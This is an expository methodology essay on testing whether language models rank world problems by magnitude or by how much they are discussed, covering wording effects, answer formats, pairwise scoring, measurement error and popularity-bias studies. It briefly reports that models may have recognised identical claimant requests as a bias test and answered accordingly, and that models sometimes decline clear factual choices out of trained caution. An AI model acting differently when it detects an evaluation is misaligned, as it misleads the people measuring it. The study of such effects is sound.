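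A tester can ask about the components of a problem's importance, such as how likely each event is, how many people it would kill, and how much money already goes to preventing it, rather than asking which problem is worse. Some of these answers can be checked against records, and the tester can combine them using a method chosen beforehand. In the cyber study, comparing only total risk would have revealed a tenfold gap, but comparing the components showed that most of the gap came from quantities rather than the chance of success.

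But a model can reproduce a component from its training data as easily as a final ranking. The $1–2 billion figure for pandemic prevention, for example, is on the same page as the 80,000 Hours list. Components are most useful when the tester has to derive the ranking from several sources and the prompt does not supply a baseline that the model can adjust slightly.

AI is a poor test of whether a model follows expert judgment or the amount of discussion, even though experts and the public disagree strongly about it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the median member of the public gave 35%. A model that answers 60% is not copying public opinion, but it could still be responding to the amount written about AI, which would also push its estimate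 up. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says it can feel as if AI is all anyone talks about, although probably only around 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

E-procurement makes a better test. Far more people write about hunger than about government purchasing systems, but by the Copenhagen figures a dollar spent on e-procurement does about seven times as much good as one spent on the nutrition package. A model that chooses e-procurement when asked about benefits per dollar is not ranking the two by how much they are discussed. Lomborg's work may be in its training data, so the tester would ideally use comparisons from an analysis that is not yet public. The tester also has to ask about the next dollar spent, because heavy attention to a problem can be a good reason to rank it lower on that measure.

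A question that resembles the title of a published list may prompt a model to recite that list. For example, "What are the world's most pressing problems?" is close to the title of the 80,000 Hours list. The tester can also ask where one more person's career would do the most good, and compare the two rankings. Suppose the ranking correlates with the published list at 0.8 under the familiar wording and at 0.4 under the new one. The extra agreement probably came from the wording, so 0.4 is the fairer figure. Both questions must ask for the same thing, since a question about size alone should produce a different ranking. Even the 0.4 may include some copying, because rewording cannot remove what the model has learned from the list.

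### When agreement is still evidence

Experts often have good reasons for their views, and a model that has absorbed those reasons has still learned something about which problems are large. Students also learn from experts, and their correct answers still have value. How the model arrived at its ranking hardly matters if the only concern is whether that ranking is sensible, but it matters a great deal if people will rely on the model for issues that no expert has ranked, because a copied list gives no guidance on those.

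A model's agreement with expert rankings is stronger evidence that it tracks magnitude when a model that tracks discussion would be less likely to agree. Suppose a model that tracks magnitude would agree with the experts on 80% of pairs of causes, and a tester initially thinks the model is equally likely to track magnitude or discussion. On pairs where the experts' ranking matches public attention, a model that tracks discussion might agree 75% of the time, so one agreement would raise the tester's probability that the model tracks magnitude only to 52%. On pairs where they differ, it might agree only 25% of the time, and one agreement would raise that probability to 76%. If the model has memorised the experts' list, it will agree in either case, so its agreement should not change the tester's estimate.

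The experts also need to be right more often than chance on the kind of question at issue. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 forecasts from 2022 that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did substantially better than educated members of the public. This is a good reason to give weight to a model's agreement with them on short-range questions, though both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. It is a much weaker reason on extinction, where the two groups' forecasts differed sixfold and their similar short-range records don't show which group a model should match.

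## Asking a model what matters: question format and post-training

A tester who has chosen a measure of magnitude still has to get the model to rank issues. The ranking can change with the wording of the question, the form of the answer and the model's post-training. Pollsters' experiments show how large the effects of wording can be.

### How wording changes people's rankings

Gallup's question about the most important problem covers only one country and the present. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, tested the effect of removing those limits. In September 2009, they randomly assigned each of 906 American adults one of four versions of the question. The table shows how many people named each issue first.

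| Version of the question | Economy or unemployment | Global warming or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Most important problem facing the country today | 49% | 1% |
| Most important problem facing the world today | 32% | 7% |
| Most important problem facing the world in the future | 21% | 14% |
| Most serious future problem for the world if nothing is done to stop it | 10% | 25% |

The environment moved from near the bottom of the list to the top. A telephone survey that November found much the same contrast between the first and last versions (2% and 21%). In a third experiment, with 3,486 people and twelve versions of the question, Yeager's team tested which wording changes affected the answers. Changing "country" to "world" raised mentions of the environment by about 10 percentage points, changing "today" to "the future" by 6, and adding "if nothing is done to stop it" by 2. Changing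 "important" to "serious" made no detectable difference.

These results help a tester tell a paraphrase from a new question. A person can name the economy as the country's problem today and global warming as the world's problem in the future without contradiction, so a model that answers those two questions differently doesn't necessarily have an unstable ranking. Its ranking probably is unstable if its answer changes when "serious" replaces "important".

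The word "worse" is ambiguous too. For Lauderdale and Blumenau (2023), in *Polarization over the Priority of Political Problems*, 4,067 people in Britain and the United States compared 41 problems in pairs. One group chose which of two single events was worse, such as one death from a shark attack or one person's falling standard of living. A second group chose the worse problem for their country, and a third chose the higher priority for their government. A fatal shark attack ranked 13th of 41 as an event and last as a national problem. Mass shootings fell from 1st to 15th, while rising prices climbed from 20th to 2nd. Lauderdale and Blumenau relate the three questions as follows:

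> badness for society = number of cases × badness of each case
>
> value of government action = effectiveness of action × badness for society

A model that answers "terrorism" when asked whether terrorism or diabetes is worse may be comparing a single attack with a single case of diabetes. A tester could easily mistake this for an effect of news coverage, because editors also favour events that are individually terrible. Asking which kills more people worldwide each year avoids the confusion.

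### Five answer formats

The same question about size can take several forms, each with its own weakness.

| Format | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | Which causes of death kill the most people? | The model has to produce the names itself, which may favour familiar ones |
| Rating | Rate the death toll from suicide from 1 to 10. | The points on the scale have no fixed meaning, and many issues may get the same score |
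| Full ranking | Put these 20 causes in order of yearly deaths. | The order of the list can influence the answer, and ties are usually impossible |
| Pairwise choice | Which kills more people, suicide or homicide? | The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of issues |
| Division of a budget | Divide $100 million among these causes. | The right answer depends on neglectedness and tractability as well as size |

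Lauderdale and Blumenau list further problems with open questions in surveys. The answers reveal little about issues below the top of the list, and many are broad, such as "the economy", which could mean inflation, wages or jobs. People may also name what they think everyone else considers important, and a model could easily do the same.

Asking a model to divide a budget tests its judgment of where the next dollar should go, not of how large each problem is. To test its judgment of size, the tester can instead ask it to divide 1,000 deaths among their causes.

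The choice of format can reverse a result. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models judge 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. The requests differed in the cause of the need and in the claimant's name, which signalled race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked groups of two to five requests, and divided $10,000 among the same groups. They rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants 0.05 to 0.09 of a point higher than white ones, but ranked Asian claimants slightly below white ones. Both effects are tiny, but an audit using only one format would have reported a bias in only one direction.

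When the requests in a group were identical except for the names, nearly every model gave each claimant the same amount. The ranking task didn't allow ties, but some models gave tied ranks anyway. When the requests also told different stories, the median model divided the money equally in only 2% of the groups that varied race, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk suggests the models may have recognised the identical requests as a test of bias, though equal treatment may also be right when the needs are the same. Likewise, a model that splits a budget equally among ten causes may be avoiding a controversial choice, so the equal split doesn't show that it considers them equally important.

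Lukk's standard prompt told the models to allocate by "funding priority" without defining it. On a subset of the requests, claimants whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received more than those whose need followed from their own choice, with a median gap of $165 across models. Defining priority as who would benefit most raised the gap to $280, and defining it as who most deserved support raised it to $381. The increase to $280 is hard to justify, since someone who quit a job may need help with the rent as much as someone who was laid off. Naming a criterion therefore changes a model's answers but doesn't ensure that the model applies only that criterion.

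The study included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are newer than the models in most of this research but no longer at the frontier. It also covered individual claimants rather than the world's problems. The closest evidence on exposure comes from Mozafari's team, who found that pairwise choices between named entities followed exposure more closely than direct scores did.

### Turning pairwise choices into scores

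The *Bradley–Terry model* converts pairwise choices into one score per issue. It assumes that the chance of choosing one issue over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

> chance of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 times about each pair among heart disease, suicide and homicide. The model picks heart disease over suicide 75 times, suicide over homicide 75 times, and heart disease over homicide 90 times. The odds in each of the first two pairs are 3 to 1, so the scores in each pair should differ by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Only differences matter, so the tester can set homicide at 0, which puts suicide at 1.10 and heart disease at 2.20. The difference of 2.20 between heart disease and homicide implies odds of 9 to 1, which matches the model's 90 choices out of 100.

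Real choices rarely fit this well. If the model had picked heart disease over homicide only 60 times, no three scores could reproduce all the results. The usual fitting procedure finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Here those scores predict 62% for each of the first two pairs and 73% for the third, so every prediction is off by 13 percentage points. Errors this large suggest that the model's choices depend on different criteria for different pairs, perhaps death tolls in one and moral gravity in another.

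The scores measure how consistently a model chooses between issues. A difference of 1.10 means the model picks the higher-scoring issue three times out of four, not that it considers that issue three times as deadly. A model that knows the death tolls perfectly would pick the deadlier cause every time, whether the difference was 10% or a thousandfold, and the fitted scores would grow without limit. Software usually prevents this by pulling the scores slightly toward zero. When a model is this consistent, a tester should compare the order of the issues with their magnitudes and ignore the distances between scores.

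Pairwise comparison works even when each pair gets few answers. Lauderdale and Blumenau had only about four answers per pair for each question in Britain, but each problem appeared in about 172 comparisons. Asking about every pair many times takes a lot of queries. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) asked ten times about each of the 10,296 pairs formed from its 144 scenarios, for a total of 102,960 queries.

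The largest pairwise study of models' preferences, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), covers much more than public problems. It used 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, ranging from "You receive a pet parrot" to AI systems gaining property rights. The researchers asked 23 models which of two states they would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. To limit the number of questions, they used an algorithm to pick the pairs likely to be most informative. They scored the answers with a *Thurstonian* model, which resembles Bradley–Terry but gives each item a normal distribution with its own average and spread. It can therefore show that an AI model is less consistent about some items than others.

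More capable models gave more coherent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular (the model preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A). The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also stayed similar across seven languages, different labels and different phrasings of the question. But a model that always chose the more discussed issue would also have no circular preferences, so coherence doesn't show where the ranking came from. The study also measured preferences between states of the world rather than judgments of which problem is larger. All the models it tested are now well behind the frontier.

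### Order effects, ties and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, because models sometimes chose the same letter whichever option it stood for. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". The researchers interpret this as a way to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Averaging the two orders turns such answers into an even split, which made the fitted scores better at predicting held-out choices.

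Averaging can also hide a mild preference. Suppose a model would pick suicide over homicide 60% of the time if order had no effect, but a bias toward answering "A" multiplies the odds of the first option by 55. The model then picks suicide 99% of the time when it comes first and 3% of the time when it comes second. The average is 51%, which looks like indifference. Adding a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model would recover the 60%, but measuring percentages so close to 0 and 100 takes many repetitions, unless the model is open and a tester can read the probabilities directly.

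Leaving out a neutral option can create a ranking that would not otherwise appear. One of the best-known results from Mazeika's team is that models value lives differently depending on the person's country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated that comparison with two rating scales, one with a midpoint for valuing the lives equally, and the ranking of countries appeared on the scale without the midpoint. People also often choose a neutral option when they have one. In Lauderdale and Blumenau's survey, 23% to 29% of answers were "They are about the same".

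Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) raised a broader objection to forced choices in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. They gave ten models the 62 statements of an online political questionnaire that allows only degrees of agreement or disagreement as answers. When the prompt listed these options but did not require choosing one, four models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the statements. Of 100 invalid answers the researchers read, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were outright refusals.

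Prompts that required a choice got more answers from some models, but the answers were unstable. Across ten wordings with the same meaning, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral 7B on 14. The researchers also had these two models take a clear side in free text, such as a blog post. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model moved in the opposite direction on any statement. This one-sided shift suggests that the format affects how readily a model agrees, so an importance test should avoid asking models to agree or disagree with statements such as "Malaria is a serious problem".

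These models date from 2023, and Mazeika's results suggest that later ones are more stable. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) also defends fixed choices as practical for a design involving millions of answers, and cites evidence that models lean the same way politically across different questionnaires. Röttger's team found partial support for this. Both models stayed in the same quadrant of the political map under all ten wordings, even though many individual answers changed. That is enough to establish a general political leaning, but testing the effect of discussion requires more consistency because the effect may appear in only a few discordant pairs.

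A tester should therefore offer a neutral option in at least one format and count "it depends" as an answer. Dropping such answers would distort the ranking if the model gives them mainly on controversial issues. Suppose a model answers "it depends" in 80 of 100 comparisons involving abortion law and chooses abortion law in 15 of the other 20. Counting only the clear choices gives abortion law a 75% win rate, but counting each neutral answer as half a win gives 55%.

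Testers can also find out why a model avoids choosing by specifying a measure. "It depends" is a sensible reply when the question is which problem matters more, because that question is ambiguous. But if the tester asks whether diabetes or tornadoes kill more people per year and the model still won't choose, ambiguity can't be the reason. The most likely explanation is a habit of caution that the model learned in post-training.

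Most of these studies measured immediate answers. Mazeika's prompt allowed only a letter, and Lukk turned off or limited the models' reasoning wherever possible. Many people now use models that reason before they reply, and reasoning can lead a model to use figures it already knows. A tester should run the whole test with and without reasoning and report the two rankings separately, because an average wouldn't show how the model ranks issues in either case.

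### What post-training may change

Post-training may make models favor balanced answers. Of the invalid answers that Röttger and colleagues read, 95% stressed that the model could not hold an opinion. Because much-discussed issues are often controversial, such training may make them look less important than the model's other answers would suggest.

Post-training may also favour familiar answers. Developers commonly ask people to choose the better of two responses, train a *reward model* to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every item in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?",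 then did the same for the "best" and the "worst" thing. The table shows how many of the ten gave significantly higher scores to words that are more common in English.

| Question | Without controls | Controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, and they also make better answers to a question about the best thing, so sentiment explains much of the first result. It cannot explain the result for "worst", where negative words are the better answers and the effect of frequency remained in eight reward models. The "worst" question is the most relevant of the three here, because "the worst thing ever" is much closer to "the most serious problem" than "the best thing ever" is.

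Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models get their preference for common words from the pretrained models they are built on. If so, post-training could reinforce an effect of exposure that one might have expected it to correct. But the study's counts of significant results don't show how strong the preference is. The study also scored single words and did not test whether a language model trained with these reward models would rank famous problems higher. Some noncommittal answers, such as "depends", scored well for both "best" and "worst", which fits the preference for balance.

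A developer can also teach a model a particular set of priorities, on purpose or through its instructions to raters. An experiment by Mazeika and colleagues suggests that this takes little data. They had one model play panels of six American citizens, with profiles based on census records, and vote on which of two outcomes was preferable. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 of these choices. Its preferences moved toward the panels', even on scenarios outside the training set. The pretraining text had not changed, so a model's ranking can change substantially while exposure stays the same.

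### Comparing base and post-trained versions

Asking two versions of one open model the same questions can show which stage of training produced an effect. The *base model* has had only pretraining, while the finished model has also had post-training. The OLMo models are a good choice because their training corpus is public. Lukk also recommends using a model with a public training pipeline, such as OLMo, to find out why models divide money equally.

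A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question put to it directly. The tester can instead place the question in a quiz, after a few solved examples on unrelated topics in which "A" and "B" are correct equally often. The model's answer is the probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. The post-trained model should get the identical quiz, then the same questions in its usual chat format. If it were tested only in chat format, the tester could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of post-training.

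Suppose that, among issues of equal magnitude, doubling an issue's exposure multiplies the odds that the base model chooses it by 1.3. If the multiplier for the finished model is 1.1 on the same quiz, post-training has weakened the effect of exposure. If the multiplier is instead 1.0 for the base model and 1.3 for the finished model, post-training has introduced the effect, perhaps through reward models that score familiar answers higher. If post-training moves a few issues sharply up or down regardless of their exposure, the developer has probably taught the model a view about them.

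Researchers must first check that the base model can do the task. If it cannot reliably choose heart disease over tornadoes as the cause of more deaths, a figure of 1.0 may mean only that it is guessing.

The tester should also run a version in which the model answers with the issue's name instead of a letter. If exposure affects the answers only when the model gives names, the effect probably comes from a tendency to produce words it has seen more often. If exposure also affects the letter answers, that is better evidence that it influences the comparison itself.

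### A protocol

The following procedure uses a list of 30 issues, of which 20 pairs are discordant.

1. Choose one measure, place and period, such as deaths worldwide in a year, and state them in every question. Turn web search off.
2. Write ten paraphrases that keep the same meaning. "Which kills more people?" and "Which causes more deaths?" are paraphrases, but "Which is worse?" is a different question.
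3. Ask about all 435 pairs with five of the paraphrases, in both orders, three times each. This takes 13,050 queries. Use the other five paraphrases for the discordant pairs only, which adds 600.
4. Collect ratings and full rankings of the same issues, and shuffle the list each time. Allow ties in one version.
5. Record refusals, ties and "it depends" as separate answers.
6. Repeat the test with reasoning turned on. Where a base version exists, run the quiz on it as well.

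Repeating an identical question shows how much chance affects a model's answer, but not how much the wording does. A model can consistently give one answer to a question and the opposite answer to a paraphrase of it. If the budget is tight, the tester should cut repetitions before paraphrases.

How closely two formats must agree before a ranking counts as the model's own is a matter of judgment, but high overall agreement is not enough. Two formats could agree on 415 of the 435 pairs, or 95%, and still disagree on all 20 discordant pairs. A reasonable standard is that the formats agree on at least 90% of all pairs, and that in each discordant pair the model makes the same choice in at least nine of the ten paraphrases after accounting for order. A model that guessed at random would pass the paraphrase test in about 2% of pairs. If the test required only four of five paraphrases to match,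 it would pass in 37.5%, or seven or eight of the 20 discordant pairs on average.

Pairs that fail should count as undecided, and the tester should report their number. If the ratings and the pairwise choices are each stable but disagree, the tester should estimate the effects of magnitude and exposure separately for each format. Röttger's team recommends limiting claims to the setting tested, and also testing models in situations that resemble real use. For importance judgments, that could mean asking the model to help a new foundation choose its first cause and checking whether its advice follows the ranking it gave when asked about the next dollar.

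## Separating discussion from magnitude when the two go together

After questioning a model, a tester has three figures for each issue: how important the model judged it, how much people discuss it, and its magnitude. Since discussion and magnitude usually rise together, the tester has to separate their effects on the model's judgment.

### Partial correlation and regression

Suppose a model's judgments correlate at 0.75 with discussion and at 0.70 with magnitude, and that discussion and magnitude correlate with each other at 0.70. Part of the 0.75 comes from magnitude, so the higher correlation with discussion doesn't show that the model follows discussion.

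A partial correlation takes that part out. The tester predicts each judgment from the issue's magnitude and notes how far the actual judgment is above or below the prediction, does the same for discussion, and correlates the two sets of deviations. The 1978 study of causes of death did something similar when it compared newspaper coverage with people's deviations from the general trend. A formula gives the answer from the three correlations:

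> (0.75 − 0.70 × 0.70) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.70²)) = 0.26 / 0.51 = 0.51

If magnitude were the only link between judgment and discussion, we would expect their correlation to be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. With discussion held constant, the correlation between judgment and magnitude is 0.37. At face value, this model uses both magnitude and discussion, and relies more on discussion.

Regression gives the result in more useful units. If the tester takes base-2 logarithms of magnitude and exposure, the two coefficients are the effects *a* and *b* defined earlier, which are the changes in judgment when magnitude or exposure doubles. The estimates become less precise as magnitude and exposure become more correlated. At a correlation of 0.70, the variance of each estimate is about twice as large as it would be with no correlation, and at 0.90 it is more than five times as large.

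### Errors in the magnitude measure

These calculations treat the recorded magnitude as the true one. Suppose two diseases each have 50,000 recorded deaths a year, but people write ten times as much about one of them. If deaths cause some of the discussion, the heavier discussion suggests that the records undercount that disease's deaths. If they do, a model that ranked the diseases by their true death tolls would put that disease higher and would appear to be following discussion.

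The size of this problem depends on the measure's *reliability*, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between issues instead of random error. To correct for the error, the tester divides each correlation that involves magnitude by the square root of the reliability. The table shows this correction for the invented example.

| Reliability of the magnitude measure | Corrected correlation of magnitude with judgment and with discussion | Partial correlation of judgment with discussion |
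|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| 0.65 | 0.87 | −0.02 |

At a reliability of 0.65, the effect disappears. A model that ranked issues only by their true magnitude could have produced all three original correlations.

Collecting more data makes this worse. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that false findings of this kind are most common when samples are large and reliability is moderate, with error rates approaching 100% in some cases. They studied claims of *incremental validity*, which hold that one factor helps predict an outcome beyond what other factors already explain. The claim that discussion influences a ranking beyond the effect of magnitude is a claim of this kind.

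Suppose only true magnitude influences a model's judgments, and it correlates at 0.70 with both those judgments and the amount of discussion. If the magnitude measure has a reliability of 0.9, the partial correlation between judgments and discussion, controlling for measured magnitude, will be about 0.09 instead of zero. With 30 issues, this correlation would pass a standard significance test about 7% of the time, close to the 5% expected from chance. With 1,000 issues, it would pass about 79% of the time.

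Error in the discussion measure has the opposite effect and hides real influence. If both measures in the original example had a reliability of 0.8, the two corrections would almost cancel and the partial correlation would return to 0.51. Correcting only one measure can therefore make the result less accurate.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat true magnitude as a hidden quantity that several measures reflect, each with its own error. For causes of death, the measures could be estimates from research groups that use different records. Two rounds of the Global Burden of Disease would not work, because they share data and therefore errors.

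With only one measure, the tester can still calculate how reliable that measure must be for the conclusion to hold, as a PLOS blog post about the paper explains. In the example, the break-even reliability is 0.70 × 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.65. The tester then has to argue that the measure is more reliable than that.

Reliability depends on the list of issues as well as the quality of the records. Suppose the recorded magnitudes are typically wrong by a factor of two. If they typically differ from their average by a factor of ten, reliability is about 0.91. If they differ by only a factor of three, it falls to about 0.6. A list of similar-sized problems therefore needs much more accurate records to be as reliable as a list that runs from shark attacks to heart disease.

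### How noise makes small risks look overrated

Random error in the model's answers can also look like bias. Suppose a model gives each of 30 causes of death its correct rank 80% of the time and a random rank the other 20%. The deadliest cause will have an average rank of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15.5 = 3.9, and the least deadly an average of 27.1. The model appears to underrate the deadliest cause and overrate the least deadly by about three places each, although its errors are random.

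Many of the causes with the most coverage for their size, such as terrorism and tornadoes, are also among the smallest. A tester who compared the model's errors with news coverage would find that the model overrates heavily covered causes, even if coverage had no influence on its ratings. Including magnitude in the regression largely solves this, because this kind of noise mainly lowers *a*.

Errors in the records produce a similar pattern, which regression cannot remove. Suppose ten causes each kill 1,000 people a year, but the records list five of them at 500 deaths and the others at 2,000. A model that correctly estimates 1,000 deaths for each cause will appear to double the risks recorded as small and halve those recorded as large.

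### Concordant and discordant pairs

Testers can instead use discordant pairs, but they also need *concordant pairs*, in which the more discussed issue is the larger one. In a discordant pair, the wrong answer is always the more discussed issue, so every mistake looks like an effect of discussion, whatever its cause.

| How a hypothetical model answers | Correct in concordant pairs | Correct in discordant pairs |
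|---|---|---|
| Compares magnitudes without error | 100% | 100% |
| Compares magnitudes but makes random mistakes in one pair in five | 80% | 80% |
| Follows discussion in one pair in five and magnitude in the rest | 100% | 80% |
| Always follows discussion | 100% | 0% |

A score of 80% on discordant pairs could result from carelessness or from the influence of discussion. Comparing the two columns distinguishes these explanations, provided the magnitudes are about equally far apart in both sets of pairs.

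Selecting discordant pairs, in which the more discussed issue has the smaller magnitude, also tends to select errors in the magnitude records. Suppose a quarter of all pairs are truly discordant and the records put 5% of pairs in the wrong order, regardless of discussion. Of every 1,000 pairs, about 238 will be truly discordant and correctly recorded, while 38 will look discordant only because the records are wrong. Nearly 14% of the apparently discordant pairs are then mistakes, compared with under 2% of the apparently concordant ones. A model that knew every true magnitude would score 86% on the discordant pairs and 98% on the concordant ones, which would look like an effect of discussion. Keeping only pairs whose magnitudes differ by much more than the likely error avoids most of this problem.

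### A balanced test with rivers, cities and peppers

Lehmann and colleagues built the most careful test of this kind so far, though it concerns entities instead of issues. They took ten attributes from Wikidata: the atomic number of elements, the height of buildings and mountains, the population of cities and countries, the heat of peppers, the social media followers of famous people, the length of rivers, the capacity of stadiums and the enrolment of universities. Most sets contained about 1,000 entities, chosen for their popularity based on page views. Each entity was paired with two random partners, one from the larger half of its set and one from the smaller half.

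They tested ten open models from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on each pair. They used three wordings to ask for the larger entity and three to ask for the smaller, each with the names in both orders, which made 12 questions per pair. In separate prompts, they asked for the figures themselves, such as a river's length in kilometres.

For every model, the figures it stated put pairs in the right order more often than its direct choices did. The smallest models chose barely better than chance. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B stated more accurate figures than some much larger models but chose less accurately, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain their errors. The scoring favoured the stated figures somewhat, because the researchers used the number closest to the truth when an answer contained several.

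To find out what else influenced the choices, Lehmann's team recorded four yes-or-no facts about each question:

- whether the larger entity was also the more popular one
- whether it came first in the question
- whether its name was closer to words such as "longest" than to words such as "shortest", according to a standard measure of how words are used together
- whether the model's own figures put the pair in the right order

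These facts can combine in 16 ways. For each wording, the researchers counted the questions in the rarest combination and kept only that many from each of the others. In the resulting subset, popularity favours the right answer exactly half the time, whether or not the other three cues do.

They then divided accuracy when a cue favoured the right answer by accuracy when it didn't. The ratio for popularity was about 1.1 to 1.25 across the models. A ratio of 1.2 could mean that a model is right 72% of the time when the more popular entity is larger and 60% when it is smaller. That model would pick the more popular entity as the larger in 56% of questions, compared with 50% for a model with no such bias.

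The order of the names had the largest effect on most of the small and mid-sized models. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position the model favoured. Word association had the weakest effect, with accuracy ratios of about 1.05 to 1.15. The effect of the model's own figures grew with model size, reaching a ratio of about 1.5 in the largest models. These ratios are hard to compare across models, because a gain of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 when accuracy starts at 50% but only about 1.13 when it starts at 80%.

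Some questions ask for the larger entity and others for the smaller, which helps to identify the kind of bias. A preference for frequently mentioned entities would raise the ratio under the first wording and lower it under the second, so the two effects would roughly cancel. An inference that famous things are big better explains the ratio that remains.

The size gap between entities could still explain the result, because the subset balances whether the more popular entity is larger but not by how much. Popular cities tend to be large, so pairs in which the more popular city is larger probably have wider gaps in population. Those pairs would be easier even for a model that did not use popularity. Lehmann's team acknowledges that balancing controls only for the cues they measured. By the formula they use, a hidden factor linked to both popularity and accuracy by a ratio of about 1.4 each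 could account for a popularity ratio of 1.1.

Chemical elements offer a partial check. The more popular element has the higher atomic number in only 24% of pairs, because light elements such as carbon and oxygen are more familiar. The popularity ratio for elements should therefore fall below 1 if it reflects uneven gaps, but stay above 1 if it reflects a belief that famous things are big.

### When models use the figures they know

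Lehmann's team also predicted each choice from popularity, word association and order alone. These predictions were right for 59% to 70% of choices, depending on the model. For the smallest models, they matched the choices better than the models' own figures did.

The largest models followed their own figures more often when the two figures were far apart and when those figures were accurate, while the smallest models showed almost no such pattern. The researchers conclude that large models switch between two strategies, using shortcuts when their knowledge is unreliable.

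A single strategy could also produce this pattern. Suppose a model adds a fixed bonus for fame to its estimate of each entity's size. The bonus would often change the answer when the sizes are close, but rarely when they are far apart. The model would seem to use its knowledge selectively even though it weighed popularity the same way every time. Both accounts predict that, in a test of issues, discussion will matter most when the problems being compared are similar in size.

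The researchers tested reasoning only on the three Qwen3 models. Reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and agreement with the models' own figures by about as much. In the two larger models, the effects of popularity, order and word association shrank to almost nothing. In Qwen3-1.7B, the effect of popularity stayed about the same.

Reasoning can change the figures a model recalls, as well as lead the model to use them. When asked directly for the heights, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686, which is the wrong order. When it reasoned about which was lower, it recalled 1,482 and 1,547 metres and answered correctly, although Mount Davis is actually 979 metres high. A better answer after reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model had the right figures all along.

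All ten models are much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Popularity may influence current models less, particularly when they reason before answering, but this study cannot establish that.

### Carrying the design over to issues

Suppose a tester starts with 100 causes of death, which form 4,950 pairs. The tester sorts the pairs into concordant and discordant ones, groups them by the ratio of the two death tolls (such as two to four, four to ten, and more than ten), and draws equal numbers of each kind from every group. This controls for the ratio, which Lehmann's design did not. The tester then asks about each pair in both orders, sometimes asking for the deadlier cause and sometimes for the less deadly one.

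If the model is right in 92% of concordant pairs and 80% of discordant pairs in the same group, the accuracy ratio is 1.15. Random mistakes can't explain the difference, since they would affect both kinds of pair equally.

It is harder to balance on whether the model's own figures are right, because a capable model will seldom put heart disease and tornadoes in the wrong order. Some of the 16 combinations will therefore be almost empty. The researchers had this problem with their smaller sets. For most models, fewer than 100 of about 4,700 questions on countries remained after balancing, or roughly one per combination for each wording. Someone testing issues should instead keep only the pairs that the model's figures order correctly and balance the other cues within them. This tests only whether discussion leads the model to make judgments that contradict its own correct figures.

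A river name's association with the word "longest" is a superficial feature, but an issue's association with "catastrophic" may reflect what informed writers think of it. Balancing issues on this association would remove some of the repeated opinion that the tester wants to detect, so it is better to report results with and without balancing.

Lehmann's team could assume that models had memorised few of the answers, because hardly any web pages compare two given rivers. That assumption is less safe for issues, since many pages compare cancer with heart disease, or climate change with pandemics. The full design also needs an agreed measure of magnitude, so it works for diseases and injuries, and perhaps for natural disasters, but not for a list that mixes war, poverty and AI.

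### When every wrong answer is the popular one

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stronger effect of popularity. The study used 12,210 factual questions from four existing datasets. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers for each question, and the researchers measured every answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views. They then made six multiple-choice versions of each question with different wrong answers. The baseline version has three random wrong answers. In the "popular trap", all three are more popular than the right answer, while the "reverse" version is meant to make the right answer the most popular.

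The study tested 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters and a few proprietary ones, all now behind the frontier. Its main evidence is the correlation between whether an answer is right and how popular it is. In the trap version, this correlation averaged −0.88 across the open models and four question sets, which the study interprets as severe bias.

But in the trap version the right answer is always the least popular, so every error is a choice of something more popular, and the correlation has to be strongly negative even for a model that ignores popularity. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Falcon-7B was right 26.1% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and its correlation was −0.87. Phi-4 was right twice as often, yet its correlation was nearly the same, at −0.86. The paper also stresses that models choose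 popular but wrong answers 66% of the time in this version, but random guessing would do so 75% of the time.

Accuracy is more informative because it should fall if popularity makes the model more likely to choose a wrong answer. The table gives averages over the 22 open models and all four question sets.

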